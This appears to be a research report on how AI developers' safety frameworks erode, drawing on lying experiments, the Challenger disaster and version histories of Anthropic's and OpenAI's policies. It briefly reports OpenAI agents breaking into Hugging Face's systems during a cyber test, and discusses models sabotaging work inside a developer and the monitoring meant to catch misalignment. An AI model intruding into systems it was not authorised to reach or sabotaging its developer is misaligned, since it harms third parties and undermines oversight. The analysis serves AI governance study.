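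The statistics in the paper give reason to doubt this solution. Wu and colleagues conclude from a second experiment that satisfaction with pay changes how lying develops over time, but they found no significant effect when they analyzed all 20 rounds (p = 0.486). They did find one in a further analysis of only five points in the task. They also report a correlation of 0.41 in a group of 65 people as non-significant, which is almost certainly a mistake. The preregistered null result from Reis and colleagues deserves more weight, though their study used a memory task and was run online, which makes the comparison imperfect.

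The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that some people settle into cheating at every opportunity. Reeck and Ariely ran three experiments with the dots task and found this in 53%, 19% and 28% of participants. Those people also answered faster once they had settled into this, as if they had stopped considering each case. But only some of them fit the idea of a slippery slope, because the switch came anywhere from the first trial to the ninetieth, and those who cheated from the first trial did not build up to it.

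Most of these constant cheaters had not changed their idea of honesty either. In the third experiment, they rated their own behaviour as less ethical than others rated their own, and they judged constant cheating about as harshly as everyone else did. This is evidence against the idea that each breach resets a person's standard, and it fits better with people knowing the standard but no longer applying it.

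In the same experiment, participants cheated less when they saw a running count of how often they had answered "left" and "right". Half of them saw this count, and the other half saw a running total of their earnings. Of those who saw their earnings, 45% ended up cheating constantly, compared with 10% of those who saw the count. The count made the pattern in their choices hard to ignore, even though nobody told them off or threatened to fine them.

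Justifications also seem to matter more than fading guilt in some settings. *A Spillover Effect of Altruistic Cheating* (2025) studied people who cheated for someone else's benefit and then continued to cheat. When the experimenters removed the altruistic excuse after the fact, the later cheating disappeared. If guilt had worn off, removing the excuse should have made little difference. Reeck and Ariely found something similar in older data from Sharma and colleagues, who had rigged a slot machine so that some participants always lost money between rounds. Among the losers, constant cheating rose from 38% in the first round to 66% in the fourth, compared with a rise from 19% to 26% among the winners. Feeling unfairly treated may have served as the excuse, although the losers' reasons for resentment were also growing.

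The claim that small lies generally grow into larger ones is not well supported. Other teams using other tasks have not consistently reproduced Garrett's finding. Nothing here contradicts Welsh's more specific result, but it needs direct replication by independent researchers. So does the bribery result, which rests on four experiments by one team. The role of excuses is supported by the most varied evidence, and it could also most easily apply to an organisation, since people can pass excuses to one another.

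### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, with the second as a backup, and hot gas was not supposed to damage either one. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had come to accept such damage in the four years before the launch.

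The presidential commission that investigated the accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, had set out the history of the joint in its 1986 report. The main steps were these:

| Launch | Flight | Damage found afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | STS-2 | Hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring | Engineers treated it as an isolated problem |
| February 1984 | 41-B | Erosion in two joints | Engineers calculated how much erosion a seal could survive and accepted some on the next flight |
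| August 1984 | 41-D | Soot had passed a primary O-ring | Flights continued |
| January 1985 | 51-C | Much more soot, in two joints, after unusually cold weather | Thiokol judged the risk acceptable |
| April 1985 | 51-B | A primary O-ring had failed to seal, and gas had eroded the backup | NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight |

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The first erosion departed from the design, and engineers investigated it. They concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and the next flights came back safely, which appeared to confirm this. The engineers then came to expect some erosion, and at the next review they asked whether the damage was within the range they had seen before. When soot got past a seal, they could apply the same reasoning, because the backup had not failed. By 1985 most flights were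 returning with some O-ring damage.

NASA had noted that erosion reached only a third of the way into an O-ring and called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, replied that the O-rings were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong and that nobody fully understood it. He also argued that surviving one flight with the fault was poor evidence that the next would be safe.

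Vaughan's explanation differs from those in the cheating experiments. She argued that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules, documented their decisions and believed that the shuttle was safe to fly. They had no guilt to suppress, because they did not think they were doing anything wrong. The slope came from using the record of successful flights as evidence for decisions about acceptable damage, each of which extended that record.

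The events of the night before the launch are the hardest test of her account. The forecast was for temperatures below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Six months earlier, one of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his superiors in a memo that lives could be lost if the joint failed. So at least some of the people closest to the problem had not come to see it as normal.

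The main criticism of Vaughan's reading is that she attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued this in an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, saying that managers wanted to launch and had the authority to override people who objected. On this view, who could say no matters much more than the gradual change in what engineers accepted.

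Both readings have some merit. Perrow's better explains the last night, when the engineers disagreed openly with the managers and lost. It explains less well why the same engineers had approved launches with damaged seals for years, or why their case looked weak when they finally objected. Even their objection to the latest step relied on a limit drawn from the earlier ones. They proposed 53°F because it was the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier launch, the one that had come back with so much soot.

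A single disaster can't show how common the process is. Researchers chose Challenger because it ended badly, and few books are written about organisations that accept small departures from a design without harm, or that notice and reverse them. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a partial second case. Insulating foam had come off and struck shuttles on earlier flights, NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance issue, and the accident investigators drew the parallel with Challenger. But both accidents involved the same agency and the same kind of vehicle, so Columbia adds little evidence about organisations in general.

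### What is different about an AI developer

A developer's staff revise a policy as a team, in writing, with months between versions. Each of these differences affects which of the processes above could occur.

The experiments on individual cheating measured what one person did with their own money at stake. A safety framework usually passes through several people, and some of them may object to a change that a single drafter would have let through. But people in groups can also leave the responsibility to one another, which Bandura described as a form of moral disengagement. Experiments have found that people often cheat more in groups than alone. Several of Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger, and its managers approved the launch anyway. This suggests that the number of reviewers matters less than whether an objection can stop the decision.

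Written records can also make later breaches either more or less likely. A student who overstates a score leaves no public record of the excuse, but a developer often publishes its reasons for a revision. Someone who wants to loosen another rule two years later can reuse an argument that worked before, and an opponent can check whether the facts it relied on are still true. The need for that check may be the most useful lesson from the experiment on altruistic cheating, where later breaches stopped when the original excuse no longer applied. But the engineers Vaughan studied also wrote everything down, and their documents helped the accepted level of damage spread from one review to the next.

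The months between policy versions make the findings about the amygdala almost irrelevant. Garrett's participants lied dozens of times within a single session, and nothing suggests that a weakened emotional response would last for months. Reeck and Ariely expect the move to constant cheating to be less likely if more time passes between breaches, because people may then treat each breach as a separate event. But if people in the bribery experiments avoided repeated corruption partly because the decisions came so close together, spacing them out might make gradual corruption easier.

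Staff turnover interrupts any process that depends on one person's conscience. A new policy lead who never agreed to the first loosening has no guilt to wear off and no past conduct to defend. But that person also has no memory of what the older rule was for, and will probably start from the current text. Vaughan's process could survive turnover because it depends on an accepted record of past decisions and the belief that they turned out well.

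The comparison with Challenger is most worrying when it comes to that belief. NASA at least recovered the boosters after each flight and could see the damage growing. A developer that reduces its testing and then releases a model without visible disaster has learned very little about how close it came to one, because the tests it dropped would have helped it find out.

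## How has Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed from version 1.0 to version 3.4?

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, the longest version history of any developer's framework. It originally promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, but later replaced this with a promise to delay in certain competitive situations. It also took on new duties to report on its models' risks. Version 3.4 was still current on 13 November 2026.

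The table follows four commitments through the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the texts of the versions. "ASL" stands for AI Safety Level, a set of protections that becomes stricter as models become more dangerous.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | When Anthropic tests or reports | Security | Defining higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (19 September 2023) | "pause the scaling" or delay deployment | Every fourfold rise in effective compute and "every 3 months" | ASL-3 must stop "non-state attackers" and make theft costly for states | "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" |
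| 2.0 (15 October 2024) | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | Fourfold rise or "six months" of later improvements | Among insiders, ASL-3 excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones | No change recorded |
| 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Same wording | No change recorded | No change recorded | "decided not to maintain" the promise |
| 2.2 (14 May 2025) | Same wording | No change recorded | ASL-3 also excludes "sophisticated insiders" | No change recorded |
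| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations | Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Keep "equally or more robust measures" than ASL-3 | A "strong argument" for safety replaces lists of controls |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (2 April to 8 July 2026) | Also "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | Same interval, with changed rules on extra reports | Same promise | Same approach, with revised thresholds |

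### Version 1.0: pause if the safeguards are not ready

Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, such as Claude 2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. The policy required ASL-3 security before Anthropic trained such a model, and ASL-3 protections against misuse before Anthropic deployed it.

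Regular testing was supposed to give enough warning. Anthropic would test for signs of the next level whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation that would have produced the same model without improvements in training methods. Tests every three months would catch improvements made after training. Anthropic aimed to make its tests trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model just below the trigger at one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, so it would still be below the dangerous level.

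If a model triggered the tests, training could continue only if the next level's security was ready. If it wasn't, Anthropic had to pause and investigate. After a false alarm, it could write better tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

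Competitors' behavior had little effect on these rules. A footnote stated that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous too, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic anticipated a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then it would consult governments first. It expected most other updates to be "incremental".

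### Version 2.0: more room for judgement

Anthropic said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. GovAI counts the commitment to pause among those that lasted until version 2.2. But version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said that if a safeguard was missing, Anthropic would reduce the risk in the meantime, which allowed temporary measures where the first version had required the company to stop and investigate.

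A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* pointed out that these interim measures had a lighter approval process. Before an ordinary deployment, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, had to share their decision and the evidence with the board, but they did not have to do this for interim measures. Such measures might protect people as well as a pause would, but outsiders can recognise a pause much more easily than they can check whether Anthropic has judged the risk correctly.

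Among other changes to testing, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests after missing a deadline by three days. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. In its review of the first year, Anthropic had found that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer. Some tests had also left out basic ways to get the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step.

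Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and would instead argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This can be more demanding, since a fixed list of tests may miss new dangers. But such an argument is harder to check than version 1.0's self-replication rule, which put a model in ASL-3 if it had a 50% success rate on listed tasks.

Self-replication no longer triggered ASL-3 and instead became a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it had originally worried about did not need ASL-3 protection. Anthropic also removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. Not every change loosened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and new reports that brought together the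 evidence on each model's abilities and safeguards.

### Two edits shortly before ASL-3 took effect

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had revised the policy twice in the previous eight weeks.

Version 2.1 ended the promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance because, Anthropic said, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. That commitment is easy to fulfil, whereas failing to keep the old promise could have stopped training. Version 2.1 still defined some dangers beyond ASL-3. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split the AI research threshold into one for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically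 accelerating progress.

The policy's changelog disclosed the dropped promise, but the summary on Anthropic's updates page mentioned only the commitment that replaced it. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The newsletter later clarified that a redline, a copy marked to show changes between versions, did discuss the change.

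Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections, and it narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote. Earlier, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

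Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, which gets past the model's protections on any request, was more likely to lead to this than theft of the weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding this group would not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried that the models themselves might carry out sabotage inside the company.

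The argument is reasonable as a comparison of likelihoods, but a thief could also give many people an unguarded model by publishing the weights. The timing makes this short edit more important, because on 22 May Anthropic had to meet a narrower standard than it would have faced ten days earlier. Its explanation does not make clear whether it could have met the old one.

### Version 3.0: plans for the company and hopes for the industry

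Anthropic justified the rewrite in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) by describing a collective action problem. It argued that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

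For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic's recommendations to developers differ greatly from its own plan. It recommends that developers secure these models against even well-resourced attackers and restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do. Its own plan includes experimental security projects, comprehensive monitoring of its AI development, alignment tests of its models and better attempts to break its own safeguards. These measures may help a great deal, but Anthropic does not promise that they will meet the standard it recommends.

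The pause commitment now appears in an appendix on competitors and applies in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which in practice means one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
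2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither duty applies if even one frontier competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic wrote version 3.0 to prepare for. Anthropic also has no duty to delay if the evidence about its competitors is unclear, and it acknowledges that it will often lack enough information.

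The new version also reverses the 2023 footnote about other companies' models. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' systems pose unavoidable risks anyway, an approach it calls marginal risk analysis. If it relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a report on how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, must approve the report.

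Version 3.0 has no compute trigger for testing. Anthropic instead promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and an additional discussion when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. For internal models that posed significant new risks, it had 30 days to publish the discussion. The 2023 rule was meant to catch a dangerous model during training, but the new deadlines fall when Anthropic is already using the model or about to release it.

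Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and it promised to keep its ASL-3 measures or replace them with others at least as robust. But it dropped its promise to have stronger protections ready before its models needed them. It also stopped listing the controls that future models would require, because it had found such lists "overly rigid", and instead asked for a strong argument that the risk was under control. It conceded that developers might disagree about what makes a good risk assessment. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic itself decides whether the arguments it promises to make are good.

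The thresholds were becoming difficult to apply by then. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. It voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The difficulty of ruling out the threshold supports Anthropic's complaint that the old rules were hard to use, but the company also replaced them just as they might have started to constrain it.

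### New reports, reviewers and complaint channels

In 2023, Anthropic promised to share the results of its evaluations "where possible". Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which must describe what the models can do, what protections are in place and how much risk remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also report noteworthy departures from the practices it previously described. Readers can therefore learn more about the company's reasoning than under the old policy, even though the policy now places fewer limits on Anthropic's decisions.

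Anthropic says it will work towards regular public external reviews, but a review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a reader could not properly judge its conclusions. Reviewers would see an almost complete report and could publish their disagreements. Neither they nor their organisation could have a financial interest in Anthropic. They would receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic could act on the report before the review was finished.

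The first version also promised that, by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, staff would have a way to report breaches of the policy. Under version 3.0, staff can report anonymously and choose between recipients, at least one of whom does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly, update the board every quarter and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. In March 2026, it published a fuller policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

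### Four revisions in just over three months

Anthropic described most of the changes in versions 3.1 to 3.4 as clarifications or refinements. Some gave outsiders or the trust more influence, and others changed when Anthropic's duties apply.

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix did not cover. This clarified that the policy permits a pause, but "consider" is one of the weaker forms of commitment on Zhu's scale. Version 3.2 did more to strengthen the policy by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and requiring the trust to approve the reviewers.

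Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in both directions:

| | Version 3.0 | From version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the model helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team |
| How much it helps | "significantly" | It can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

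A model must now provide more help to cross the threshold, but the weapon can be less destructive. Whether a given model would cross it earlier or later than before depends on which condition is harder to meet.

The threshold for automated AI research matters even more, because it determines when Anthropic's duties to delay apply and when an external review may be required. In version 3.0, a model crossed this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

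Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further. Doubling the pace is a demanding test because progress compounds. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

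Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be crossed just because AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, if the overall pace was level or slowing. A reader of the earlier version might have counted that case. Anthropic excludes it because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not show. It also replaced its baseline of the years 2018 to 2024 with a less fixed one, and now compares progress with the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant help from AI.

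Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to indicate where it has removed material from the public version of a report, but no longer requires it to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must see the complete report, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth as reasons. The change matters because version 3.0 had presented employees as a check on excessive redaction.

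A report may now also describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used all 30 days for its report of 14 August 2026, which covers risks up to 15 July. The company wanted to avoid rushed analysis of very recent changes.

Some differences show up only in a side-by-side comparison of the texts. Under version 3.0, any risk in the policy, including biological weapons, could bring an internal model within the reporting rules, but under version 3.4 only risks from misalignment or automated research can. Version 3.0 also required separate internal reviewers to comment on each Risk Report, while version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic seek "comprehensive internal feedback".

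### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic moved many of its plans for stronger protections into a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and can change them without issuing a new version of the policy. By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had logged twelve updates. Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording and target dates, so readers can compare the results with the first promise:

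| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that outperforms human testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| First phase of a simulated high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with some parts incomplete |

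The automated search for jailbreaks clearly met the standard Anthropic set in advance. Across eight questions and three generations of safeguards, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days, while the human competitions had taken weeks or months.

The simulated research environment is a more mixed case. Ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic postponed it to move people onto broader security improvements. The company later built a prototype but did not focus on the physical security controls in the original goal. This does not clearly violate Anthropic's promise to avoid weakening goals simply because it can't achieve them, since the company said it was putting another priority first.

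The retired goal concerned the constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic had kept the public version up to date and built the document into its alignment assessments. But it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than intended, and it stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Three months earlier, it had also changed the 90-day deadline for publishing a new constitution, so that the period would start when Anthropic deployed a model trained on the new text instead of when it updated the text internally. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the change could allow a much longer delay.

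Version 3.4 of the main policy still lists systematic alignment assessments among Anthropic's plans for models that automate AI research. However, a footnote describes this list as only a summary of commitments made elsewhere, and the Roadmap goal that contained the details is no longer in force.

The weaker pause commitment could matter as soon as early 2027. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams by then, but its target date for a broad set of security improvements is 1 July 2027. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause if a model's abilities outpaced the required security, whereas version 3.4 requires a delay only in the two situations described in its appendix.

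### Did version 3.0 break a promise?

Mowshowitz thinks the main change is that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first. He argues that withdrawing a promise hurts a company, even if the promise was a mistake and the company had a strong reason to change course. He objects that if Anthropic can drop its central promise when keeping it looks too burdensome, outsiders have less reason to trust whatever replaces it.

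Karnofsky defends the change by pointing to Anthropic's right to revise the policy and its long-standing warning about competitors. But he accepts that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could not give in to the Sirens.

Version 1.0 supports Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic had a general right to revise the policy, but it gives much less support to his point about competitors. Its emergency clause was about a rogue state on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, a very different case from a rival company with weaker safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, Anthropic also encouraged people to take the pause commitment seriously, calling it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

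Anthropic withdrew the rule openly, publishing both the new text and its reasons, rather than secretly violating it. But the pause was most valuable as a promise about what the company would do under competitive pressure, and Anthropic made it conditional because of that pressure. Anthropic itself said that the situation it feared, having to pause while less careful developers carried on, had "not yet arisen". People who had relied on the 2023 promise therefore have a fair complaint, even if Anthropic is right that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe.

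## How have the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI changed?

OpenAI weakened far more commitments than it strengthened in the only revision of its framework, but in August 2026 it held back a large training run partly because of that framework. Google DeepMind loosened its framework in 2025 and mostly tightened it in 2026. Meta added dozens of commitments but softened its response to high-risk models. xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing a list of changes or a reason for any of them.

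Zhu compared most of these versions commitment by commitment and counted the material changes:

| Revision | Date of new version | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 15 April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 7 April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
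| xAI, first to second draft | 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, second draft to August version | 20 August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, August to December version | 30 December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, December to June version | 30 June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

A commitment that became stricter in one way and looser in another counts as weakened, so the table somewhat overstates the loosening. Zhu decided the final codes with help from Claude models, and no one else coded the changes independently. A minor procedural promise also counts as much as a promise to stop training, so the individual changes matter more than the totals.

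### OpenAI's version 2

OpenAI published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Two months before version 2 came out, OpenAI (2025) said it was drawing on real-world testing, expert feedback and new research. Parts of version 2 support this. In the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had helped inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

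Some of the loosening in OpenAI's framework is in a footnote about models made from other models, for example by distillation, fine-tuning (further training) or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely so that the model takes less computing power to run). If OpenAI has already decided that the original model is below the High threshold, the new one "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe it is significantly more capable.

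The footnote seems both to reflect what OpenAI has learned and to loosen its framework. The exemption is sensible for a quantised copy, which will rarely be more capable than the original, but fine-tuning can add abilities, and testing is the usual way to find out whether it has. OpenAI's list of changes does not mention the footnote. Elsewhere in the document, the company said it was releasing models more often and needed evaluations that could keep up, which may be why it wanted the exemption.

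The change to outside testing is harder to defend. In the beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. In version 2, it promises to work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". OpenAI can therefore release a model without any outside test and not break its promise. This change reads as loosening, and OpenAI gave no reason for it.

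OpenAI's practice has since moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot includes a secure on-site environment and rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. It goes beyond what version 2 of the framework requires, but OpenAI could end it without breaking or revising the framework.

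The best-publicised change was OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the risks it tracks, which Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the framework, which covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It also thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and said it would continue to address political manipulation through its other policies.

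In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to some of the dangers of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking them. He pointed to the beta's highest threshold, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. It is hard to see why the harm from such a model would necessarily stay below OpenAI's limit. OpenAI disclosed and explained the change, but it still reads as loosening because the explanation relies on a definition of the framework's purpose, not on anything the company had learned about persuasion.

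OpenAI gave more specific reasons for two similar moves. It stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also split the old category of "model autonomy", keeping AI self-improvement as a tracked risk but making long-range autonomy and self-replication subjects for further research. OpenAI thought its accounts of how those two could cause harm were not yet mature. These changes seem to be both learning and loosening, since OpenAI had learned that it could not measure some risks well and responded by promising less about them.

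The clearest strengthening concerns misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. OpenAI now requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model with High cybersecurity abilities internally at large scale. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch welcomed the attention to internal use and noted that the beta had only one sentence on misalignment. But it called the standard for safeguards "super vague" because they need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI had presented the requirements behind that phrase as stronger than before in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of version 2.

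### A separate framework for the law

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* is stricter than its Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers any single incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold. It also brings back manipulation as a risk category, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has not defined any levels of danger for it. OpenAI prefers to address manipulation by monitoring models after release. It promises to publish any material changes to the document, with its justifications, within 30 days.

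The wording on outside experts is even weaker, since OpenAI "may solicit" their input. The document's top level for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of the Critical threshold almost word for word, but it omits the important rule that OpenAI will halt development of a model that reaches it. OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. The halt rule still applies under the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has named the new document as its official framework under California's law. Overall, the new document is an addition rather than a loosening, provided that OpenAI keeps both.

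### Did the framework make OpenAI pause?

Under version 2, if a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

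The rule first came into play with a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI's own posts give a more complicated history:

- **Before the rating:** OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra had no part in this. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. The pause covered its latest models, including some of Astra's training.
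- **7 August 2026:** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements.
- **18 August:** The largest run it had planned was still on hold.
- **28 August:** It restarted a large run that it had held back.
- **1 September:** It declared Astra Critical, the first of its models at that level, and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

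So the two-week pause was a response to the break-in, not the Critical rating. OpenAI attributed its wider slowdown to both. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

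The framework did have some effect of its own. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the 7 August restrictions to the possible Critical rating. OpenAI also extended its monitoring that day to every use of Astra with tools. It acted before it was sure of the rating, as a cautious reading of the framework would recommend.

But OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra. It continued any training and tests that met the new requirements, and it restarted the large run four days before it announced that the model was Critical. OpenAI could argue that the halt rule did not apply until the company had confirmed the rating, or that its new security requirements met the standard the rule required. Version 2 does not settle this, because it describes safeguards in detail only for High models.

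In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Instead, it set the requirements while already dealing with such a model, and said that its approach now extended "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to develop the framework further, but Zhu's collection from September 2026 contains no version 3. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a separate web page published that November, describes safeguards from training to deployment.

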